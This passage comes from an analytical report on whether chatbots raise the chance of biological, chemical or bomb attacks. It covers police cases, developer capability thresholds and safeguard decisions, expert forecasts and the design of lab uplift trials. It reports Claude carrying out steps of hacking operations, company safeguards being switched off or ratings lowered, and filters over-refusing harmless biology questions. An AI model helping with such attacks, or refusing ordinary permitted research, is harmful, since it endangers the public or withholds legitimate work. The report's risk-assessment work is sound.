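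OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell American police, and federal law did not require it to. In one conversation, a user who had received instructions for making a toxin said he intended to kill his parents. OpenAI did not report this either, according to Antena 3. The company said it alerts the authorities only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, according to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills that would require companies to report users who seek information about weapons of mass destruction.

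OpenAI also said that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could hurt people, and that it tests every model before release. The Journal's account of the company's internal decisions is less reassuring. According to The Decoder, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would also hinder health researchers.

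"Hundreds" is a small share of ChatGPT's users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used it every week, so 500 people would be fewer than one in a million. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only people OpenAI noticed. Many of those who asked may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, but the user who spoke of killing his parents shows that not all of them were.

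This is the closest thing to public evidence on whether chatbots increase the number of people who try to cause harm, but it is far from answering the question. There is no comparable figure for how many people asked a search engine the same questions before 2025. A rise in dangerous questions to ChatGPT could mean that more people are interested, that the same people have moved from Google, that ChatGPT has more users, or that OpenAI has become better at detecting such questions.

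### Three cases from police investigations

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people nearby. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, had shot himself moments earlier. Las Vegas police said the following week that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. They published some of his questions, which concerned explosives, ammunition and fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

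Police records show that Livelsberger asked those questions. OpenAI said that ChatGPT replied with information publicly available on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for questions as general as the published ones. Livelsberger had years of military training, and an official of the federal agency that investigates explosives said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that background. This makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT raised his abilities, though it may have saved him some time.

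The second case is a car bombing outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. It killed Guy Edward Bartkus, whom the FBI identified as the bomber, and injured four other people. The main public record is a federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with materials. According to the complaint, records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching explosives a few days before Park came to stay with him in the winter before the bombing.

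The same complaint alleges that Park shipped Bartkus large amounts of a chemical used in explosives, and that the two men experimented together in Bartkus's garage. Investigators also said they had found a written explosives recipe at Park's home. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the allegations against him were never tested at trial. If they are true, Bartkus had materials and help from Park, and at least one source of instructions besides the chatbot. Bomb-making instructions were also on the internet long before chatbots. Prosecutors in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing case, for example, said that one of the bombers had downloaded an online magazine that contained them.

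The third case is closer to biology but less well documented. Police in India arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot involving a toxin, and his ChatGPT history was part of the evidence, according to a magazine article reposted by Sarkari Forms. The arrest does not prove he was guilty, and the chat history does not show how far he had got or whether the answers helped him. As a doctor, he could have understood much of the medical literature without a chatbot.

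### Why a case can show use but not uplift

Police have no comparison group, so in the Las Vegas case they could see that a man had used ChatGPT but not how he would have managed without it.

Counting cases does not solve the problem, because chatbots have become common. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30. If chatbots made no difference at all, a large share of young offenders would still have a chat history, just as they would have a search history and a phone. The following relation makes the difficulty exact:

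successful offenders with a chatbot ÷ successful offenders without = (people who try with a chatbot ÷ people who try without) × risk ratio

Suppose police find 20 bombers who used a chatbot and 10 who did not. If 100 people had tried with a chatbot and 100 without, the success rates would be 20% and 10%, and the chatbot would have doubled the chance of success. If 200 people had tried with a chatbot and 100 without, both rates would be 10%, and the chatbot would have made no difference. The police files would be the same in both cases, so investigators also need to know how many people tried and failed, and most of those people are never noticed.

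Because the files leave out failed attempts, they can also hide cases where a chatbot made an attacker less likely to succeed. Someone who follows a wrong answer, gets nowhere and gives up commits no crime that police will investigate. Hong and colleagues could count such people because everyone in their trial worked in the same laboratory. The files also leave out crimes that a chatbot helped with but nobody detected, such as a poisoning that a doctor records as a natural death.

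Chat logs are easier to find and interpret than most other sources. They record a person's questions in full sentences, with dates and answers. A search history can also be recovered, but it shows only which pages someone opened, not what they learned. A library book or a friend's advice may leave no record. Reporters also have more reason to mention a chatbot than a search engine, because a bomber's use of Google isn't news. All of this makes chatbots look more important in criminal cases than they may have been.

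A chat log would be much stronger evidence if it showed that someone had failed with other sources, described the failure to a chatbot and then succeeded by following its advice. Company records could contain conversations like that, but companies seldom learn what a user went on to do. The police usually know how a crime turned out, but they see only the people who got as far as committing or attempting one.

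### Crimes that need little skill and projects that need a laboratory

The police cases involve explosives or a toxin, while most of this dispute is about organisms that can cause an epidemic. Reasoning from one to the other is risky because information makes up such a different share of the difficulty in each. The table uses invented numbers and splits each project into getting the information right and doing everything else. The overall chance of success is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second.

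| Project | Information right, search → chatbot | Everything else | Overall chance, search → chatbot | Risk ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude attack with things on general sale | 80% → 95% | 90% | 72% → 85.5% | 1.19 | 13.5 points |
| A novice attempting long laboratory work | 20% → 70% | 5% | 1% → 3.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 points |
| A trained team with its own laboratory | 80% → 90% | 60% | 48% → 54% | 1.13 | 6 points |

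In a crude attack, better information translates almost fully into a better chance of success. But that information is already easy to find, so a chatbot can improve little on a search engine. OpenAI's answer about Las Vegas is therefore most convincing for the kind of crime where information matters most. It is less convincing for questions about poisons, where a searcher may find many unreliable pages and a chatbot could pick out the right one. The reviewers' finding that some of ChatGPT's answers were accurate is more worrying for poisons than it would be for a virus, because someone with the right information faces fewer practical obstacles to using a poison.

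The novice in the laboratory gets much more information but benefits less from it. A gain of 2.5 percentage points in the middle row could still matter more than 13.5 points in the top row, because an epidemic could kill far more people than a crude bomb. The possible death toll is a reason to worry about small changes in biology, but it doesn't show that the change has happened.

Computer crime has no laboratory stage, and a model can do the work as well as describe it. Anthropic says AI carried out or coordinated steps of the attack in most of the hacking operations it disrupted. One intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic also says several of these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That comparison with the past has no control group, but the logs record Claude performing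 tasks that no search engine can.

Anthropic's five biology cases belong nearest the bottom row. At least some of these scientists had access to specialised laboratories, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. If any such group did want a weapon, it could put good advice into practice in the lab more easily than the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could. But specialists also need less advice, and neither the police files nor Anthropic's logs can show which effect is larger.

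## Judgements by developers and forecasters

Before each release, AI companies have to decide how much protection a model needs without waiting for a conclusive trial. They have only test scores, small trials and expert opinion to go on. Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that they define in advance. Anthropic describes its commitments as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

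### The burden of proof

In biology, both companies have a threshold for models that help people with little expertise. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. A model meets CB-1, Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Neither definition includes a number, so the companies have to judge what counts as meaningful or significant help.

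Developers also have to decide what to do when the evidence neither shows that a model gives dangerous uplift nor rules it out. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, found no uplift on its main outcome, but its confidence interval was too wide to rule out that chatbots doubled a novice's chance of success. After this result, a company would keep its safeguards on if it required proof of safety before removing them, but would do nothing if it required proof of uplift before acting.

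Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to apply a higher standard of protection if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Small trials rarely settle that question, so under this rule they tend to lead to more protection. A company may therefore activate its biological safeguards only because its tests were inconclusive, which makes the resulting announcements easy to misread.

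### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stronger set of protections. The company said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, although it had concluded that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training because test results were improving.

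Anthropic's planning trial helps explain the decision. The ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 was below the company's acceptable limit of 2.8, but the groups were small. Even if the published ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true ratio could easily have been above the limit.

The ASL-3 measures include filters that check questions and answers as the model runs, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing its weights. Anthropic aimed the filters at extended help with a weapons project that goes beyond "what is already possible without large language models". They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up with a search engine, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent.

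OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the High threshold but gave it that rating as a precaution. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that although each recent improvement looked minor by itself, several together could take a model across. Comparing each model only with the one before could miss this.

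The evidence behind the rating was mixed. When OpenAI asked models to correct errors in laboratory protocols, the agent did better than its predecessors but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, thought it could cut days of research to minutes. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, because some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

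None of the biology evaluations that OpenAI lists compared novices who had the agent with novices who had a search engine, so the company was applying a threshold about novices without a trial of novices. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, presenting a precaution as a finding. OpenAI used the same cautious wording when it rated gpt-5-thinking High that August.

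### Known and novel weapons in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of them. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that it is difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5 crosses the CB-1 threshold for known weapons. The company treated the model as having crossed it, and said it would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

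In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This judgement is closer to a finding of uplift than the decisions of 2025. Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Mythos 5, to provide limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability.

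A second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest sign that the model might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhD-level training, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days on average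 without AI.

Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The figure of 72.5 days is an estimate. Anthropic describes an internet-only group for just one of the human trials in the card, a chemistry trial, and that group had three people.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and often went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Even so, the company said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expects the model to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and to materially increase their chances of success. The model can do this and still fall short of CB-2, because a team that already has the rare specialist can still benefit from its help.

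The statement marks a change from Anthropic's view of its older models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company considered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 too weak to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it does not believe states are making this a priority.

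Two weeks before it published the June card, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. However, a model that significantly helps well-resourced teams would probably help moderately resourced ones too, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

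Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It classed Mythos 5 as CB-1 because it lacked evidence to the contrary, but it placed the same model "near the border" of CB-2 and decided that it had not crossed. A model near the border would have failed the 2025 test of being sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic had since rewritten its policy, and it gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biological research. Still, it resolved the doubt more cautiously at CB-1, where it already had established safeguards, than at CB-2, where its protections against sophisticated states were still under development.

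### Forecasts of an epidemic

Unlike developers, who judge what a model can do, forecasters estimate how likely a disaster is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2026.

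Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast is not necessarily 1.5% now. Someone who thought the achievement was years away might reason that, if it came early, AI in general must be advancing much faster than expected, and raise their estimate for that reason. The increase therefore reflects more than the effect of a high test score on the risk.

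The answers are also hard to reconcile. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. This was slightly lower than the figure for the scenario with a high test score, even though making live virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. The forecasts are better evidence that experts connect AI capabilities with a several-fold increase in risk than of the exact size of the increase.

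*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar range with a model that combines historical cases and expert estimates. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them design attack plans. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the total depends heavily on how severe the model assumes an epidemic would be.

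Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence on the first condition. The upper limit of its confidence interval for the core tasks was a gain of 6.9 percentage points, and those tasks were simpler than making influenza virus. Models from mid-2025 had probably not met the ten-point condition, at least for people like the trial's participants.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The trial's results can also be used to check forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial's size.

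| Source | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Chance may explain why the forecast for the internet-only group was too high. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast for the chatbot group was too high by far more than chance can explain. If the true rate were 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would be expected to succeed, and four or fewer successes would almost never happen.

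The virologists made a different mistake from the other forecasters. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without a chatbot, but they expected chatbots to raise success by only a third, which is close to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate. Like the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other forecasters could also be due to chance.

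Anthropic and OpenAI base their decisions partly on ratings from biologists who try a model and judge how much it would help someone else. If experts overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory, those ratings will tend to be too high. The experts' forecasting error is much weaker evidence about their ratings of how much a model helps skilled teams, because the trial included no such teams.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey had instead underestimated how soon AI would match the best virologists on a test. The two surveys suggest that experts underestimated AI's progress on tests and assumed too readily that high scores would help novices in the laboratory.

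After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters again estimated the risk that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Thirty kept their original estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change compared with the original disagreement. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, partly because forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

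They expected 7% of novices with chatbots to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may prove too low, because the same field greatly underestimated progress on tests, and because newer models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. Parry and colleagues also asked how a larger effect would change the likelihood of an outbreak. If 25% of people with chatbots succeeded and only 5% without, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters evidently think laboratory skill matters but other obstacles would remain.

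Hong and colleagues cite works including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, for the view that AI-driven biological risk is one of the most important emerging risks to study. They also cite the report for the point that little research has tested whether models' high test scores translate into better human performance in physical laboratories. The two views are compatible, and the companies' precautionary decisions reflect both.

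### Precaution and its costs

The argument for precaution is that a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, which is much worse than the delay to some research that an unnecessary filter causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey included a scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza virus. The median expert thought that protecting AI models against jailbreaking and legally requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders would together lower the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% in that scenario. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent about 850 expected deaths a year. Only part of the reduction would come from AI companies' safeguards, and the scenario is far beyond what any public laboratory trial has found.

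*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. A company that waited for certainty would have to release the model first and learn from what people did with it. It is also easier to relax safeguards than to undo a release, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if they proved unnecessary.

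Critics can reply that the companies assess their own models. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, runs most of the evaluations, and leaves the final decision to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Outside organisations such as Deloitte and SecureBio contribute only tests and reviews. Anthropic can also change the standard, as it did when it revised the CB-2 threshold shortly before publishing a close judgement under it. The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating while staff were still finding problematic answers raises a similar concern.

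A rating is also weak evidence that the safeguards are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months and that Anthropic had downgraded its February verdict. The information came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and outsiders learned of the failure only because the company chose to look and to publish.

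When a company rates the danger of its own model, its interests could bias the rating either way. A strict rating makes the product less useful and may send customers to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to find its model safe. But a rating that sounds dangerous adds to the company's reputation for building powerful models, which is also valuable. Outside evaluators with access to the unpublished results would help reduce both biases.

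The other objection is that cautious filters refuse legitimate work. Anthropic admitted when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the reviewer thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who triggers the filter in the ordinary app therefore still gets an answer, but from the weaker model. The difference may be small for a student's question but large for someone designing a vaccine, who needs the same advanced abilities that Anthropic is trying to restrict. Anthropic is introducing a programme that gives vetted users access to those abilities, which helps researchers who can pass the vetting.

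## What a decisive study would need

AI companies rely on precaution partly because no trial so far could have settled the question. A decisive trial would need enough participants to either detect or rule out a dangerous gain from using chatbots.

### How many people

The number depends heavily on how often people succeed without a chatbot. Statisticians often use this approximation to compare two success rates:

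n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the success rate with only the internet, and p₂ is the rate with a chatbot. The strictness of the test determines z₁, which is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, determines z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, the first term is about 7.85.

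If chatbots double the success rate from 20% to 40%, the square bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the squared difference is 0.04, so the trial needs 7.85 × 10, or about 80 people in each group. If they double it from 6.6% to 13.2%, the bracket is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, so the trial needs about 320 people in each group. For any doubling from a starting rate p₁, the formula simplifies to 7.85 × (3/p₁ − 5), so halving the starting rate more than doubles the number of people needed.

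Hong and colleagues observed the starting rate of 6.6% in their laboratory trial. They had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test required about 75 people per group, and they recruited almost exactly that many. For the internet-only group, their estimate was close for cell culture (53% expected, 55% observed) but much too high for cloning (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed).

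Hong and colleagues later estimated 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which is a risk ratio of 1.9 at their low starting rate. The two ratios differ more when success is common. If the starting success rate is 50%, doubling the odds raises it only to 67%, a risk ratio of 1.33.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a risk ratio of 2.1 but an odds ratio of 2.9, or nearly triple the odds. The 36% therefore applies to a smaller effect than the one they designed the trial to detect. Even for tripled odds, the low success rate cut the power from the planned 90% to 73%.

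The table gives approximate group sizes for 80% power and a two-sided test. The last column uses the stricter threshold of 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims because false positives can set bad precedents in a young field.

| Change in success rate | People per group, p < 0.05 | People per group, p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
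| 20% to 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 55% to 69%, as observed in cell culture | 200 | 330 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% | 320 | 540 |
| 6.6% to 8.7%, the pooled estimate for the core tasks | 2,500 | 4,200 |

No one is likely to recruit 5,000 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work, so a trial of this kind can't confirm a gain as small as the one in the bottom row. It could still rule out a larger gain. If chatbots make no difference and the starting rate is 6.6%, a trial with about 300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five percentage points with a one-sided 5% test.

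The Los Alamos team prefer detailed observation to significance tests. They argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. AI companies do face something like that decision when they choose whether a model needs stricter safeguards. Still, detailed observation is easy to add once participants are in the laboratory, and the notebooks and transcripts from the 2025 trial showed how often people had worked from bad plans. A large trial should therefore include both significance tests and detailed observation. When researchers can run only a small trial, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that they state clearly what it does and doesn't have the power to show.

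### Whom to test

The main argument for testing people with some training is that they need less help. A trained biologist who is stuck at one step may need only one good answer, and can ask a precise question and recognise a bad reply. Such people will probably benefit from a better model before novices do, so a company that waits for novices to succeed may notice the danger late. There is also a precedent for an attack by a trained person. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before any trial.

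Novices, however, far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million, novice or expert, would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

But the danger a chatbot adds depends on both the size of each group and how much the chatbot changes that group's chance of success. Suppose it raises the experts' chance from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.02 expected successes. If it raises the novices' chance from zero to one in 100,000, that adds 0.003, so the experts matter more. If it raises the novices' chance to one in 1,000 instead, that adds 0.3, and the novices matter much more. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for either group.

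No one appeared to have published a laboratory trial with trained users by mid-2026. Recent science graduates would be a good choice for the first one, because they are more numerous than people with doctorates and have less to learn than complete novices. A larger share of them than of novices would probably complete the tasks, so the trial could be smaller. If 20% could complete the tasks with only the internet, 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate among chatbot users.

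Experts are harder to compare because their experience varies widely. A researcher with three years of cell culture and a professor with twenty years of virology could both qualify. One solution is a crossover design, which compares each person with themselves. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten of their participants. Each expert would do two different tasks of similar difficulty, half using the chatbot for the first task and half for the second. But those who use the chatbot first may apply what they learned from it to the second task, which would make the chatbot look less useful than it is.

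Participants also differ in how well they use chatbots. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials give more training than their four hours. This could include demonstrations of practical uses, such as photographing cells and asking the chatbot whether they look healthy. Better training would bring the result closer to what a skilled user could achieve but further from what an ordinary novice would, so researchers need to decide which they want to estimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) asks developers to report participants' expertise in biology and experience with the AI system, so that readers can judge whom a result applies to.

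A real attacker's motivation is the hardest thing for a study to reproduce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance. A participant paid by the hour has less reason to persist than someone with a cause. A large prize for success would narrow this gap, but it would also tempt people in the internet-only group to use a chatbot at home.

### What to compare

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift over conventional tools should be a core measure in AI safety research. That requires researchers to decide what counts as a conventional tool. *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND's 2025 guidance on uplift studies, found that many companies' capability thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI help.

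A full trial would need four groups to separate the effects of AI in search, the chatbot and its safeguards.

| Group | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search without AI summaries | – | – |
| 2. Search as it is now, with AI summaries | Group 1 | What AI has added to ordinary search |
| 3. Search without AI summaries, and a chatbot without safeguards | Group 1 | What the model adds when nothing holds it back |
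| 4. Search without AI summaries, and the same chatbot with safeguards | Group 3 | How much help the safeguards take away |

If success rates matched those of the 2025 trial, the study would need four groups of 320, or 1,280 people. Researchers could start with only groups 1 and 3, which would take 640 people, and add the other two if the unrestricted chatbot helped people a lot.

Even the first group can't be completely free of AI. Researchers can block summaries and chatbot sites, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that much new material on ordinary websites also comes from AI. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot after hours or hear about its advice from someone in the other group. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk of shared advice by putting the two groups in separate rooms. Researchers can also assign whole classes or sites, instead of individuals, to each condition. That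 limits sharing but requires more participants, because people in the same class tend to get similar results.

Researchers must also decide what kind of AI to test. Some AI systems, called agents, carry out tasks as well as answering questions. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that combining agents with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone. A trial that gives participants only a chat window could therefore underestimate what they could do with current products. A more demanding test would give trained users the full set of tools.

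### Which tasks and outcomes

Nobody can run this trial on a dangerous organism, so the tasks have to be harmless versions of the relevant work. They should also form one long project, in which an early mistake causes trouble later. The two published laboratory studies each met part of this requirement. The Los Alamos pilot was a single project but lasted only three days. Hong and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks, but they deliberately chose materials that did not fit together, as a safety measure. A longer project that ends in a harmless product, like the pilot's proinsulin, could avoid both limitations.

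If such a project is too unlike the dangerous work, even a perfectly run trial would give what *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". The resemblance is difficult to establish in public. Specialists could compare the two confidentially and publish only a rating of how similar they are in difficulty. Outsiders could not fully check the rating, but without one they would have to guess.

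Joining the tasks would make completion rarer still, so the study would need more people. Researchers could limit this increase by making the main outcome the number of steps each person completes, instead of whether they finish. A step count gives more information than pass or fail, and Hong and colleagues' analysis of 22 steps provides a model. But if a chatbot helps people start and then misleads them near the end, a step count would miss the most important effect, so the study should also report completion as a second outcome.

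Before any participant begins, the researchers should register both outcomes, the statistical test, and the smallest gain they would consider important. They should also register a fallback test in case very few participants succeed. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues had to replace their registered test because it is unreliable when successes are that rare. They did so before learning who had been in which group, but registering a fallback would have avoided any doubt about the change.

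A single trial might still mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study with new participants, they typically find an effect less than half as large as the original. A large gain in a first trial would be reason enough for a company to strengthen its safeguards, but a second team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact figure.

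### Results that go out of date

When Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, the models that participants had mostly used had been available for nearly eight months or longer. A trial with four times as many people would probably take longer to organise, so its models would be even older when the results appeared.

*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to keep the model version fixed throughout a study, so that everyone receives the same treatment. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, which kept the trial more up to date but made it harder to tell which model produced the result. Fixing the version is better for a trial meant to settle a dispute, because a clear finding about a known model is easier to build on. The finding will still become outdated, as *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges.

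A study that finds little danger should give a date after which its result shouldn't be relied on. If a 2026 model gives people little dangerous help, that is only weak evidence about a more capable model from 2027. A finding of harm mostly doesn't need such a date, because the later model can probably give the same help unless its safeguards stop it.

Medicine partly solves this problem with platform trials, which keep running and add new treatments as they become available. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way. A permanent laboratory trial could enrol a few dozen people every few months, some with only the internet and the rest with the newest models. Results from the internet-only groups could be pooled across rounds, because AI-free search changes more slowly than chatbots do. Each new model would still need some internet-only participants enrolled at the same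 time, since recruitment and laboratory conditions change.

### How much uplift is meaningful

Even a very precise result would not settle the dispute unless people had agreed how much uplift is too much. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, found that all of the forum's member companies, not only OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the level that concerns them with vague words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

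| Company | Whom the AI helps | Level of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person, for its "High" level | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |
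| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |

The last column could matter as much as the third. A fixed year avoids the "boiling frog" problem, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes. It is also hard to reproduce in a trial, because researchers can switch off AI summaries but can't remove every useful page published since 2021.

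A study can't define meaningful uplift by a ratio alone. Suppose a chatbot doubles an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds one success every ten years if 100 people try each year, but one every thousand years if only one person does. The same doubling could be alarming or minor, depending on how many people try and how many people each success would kill.

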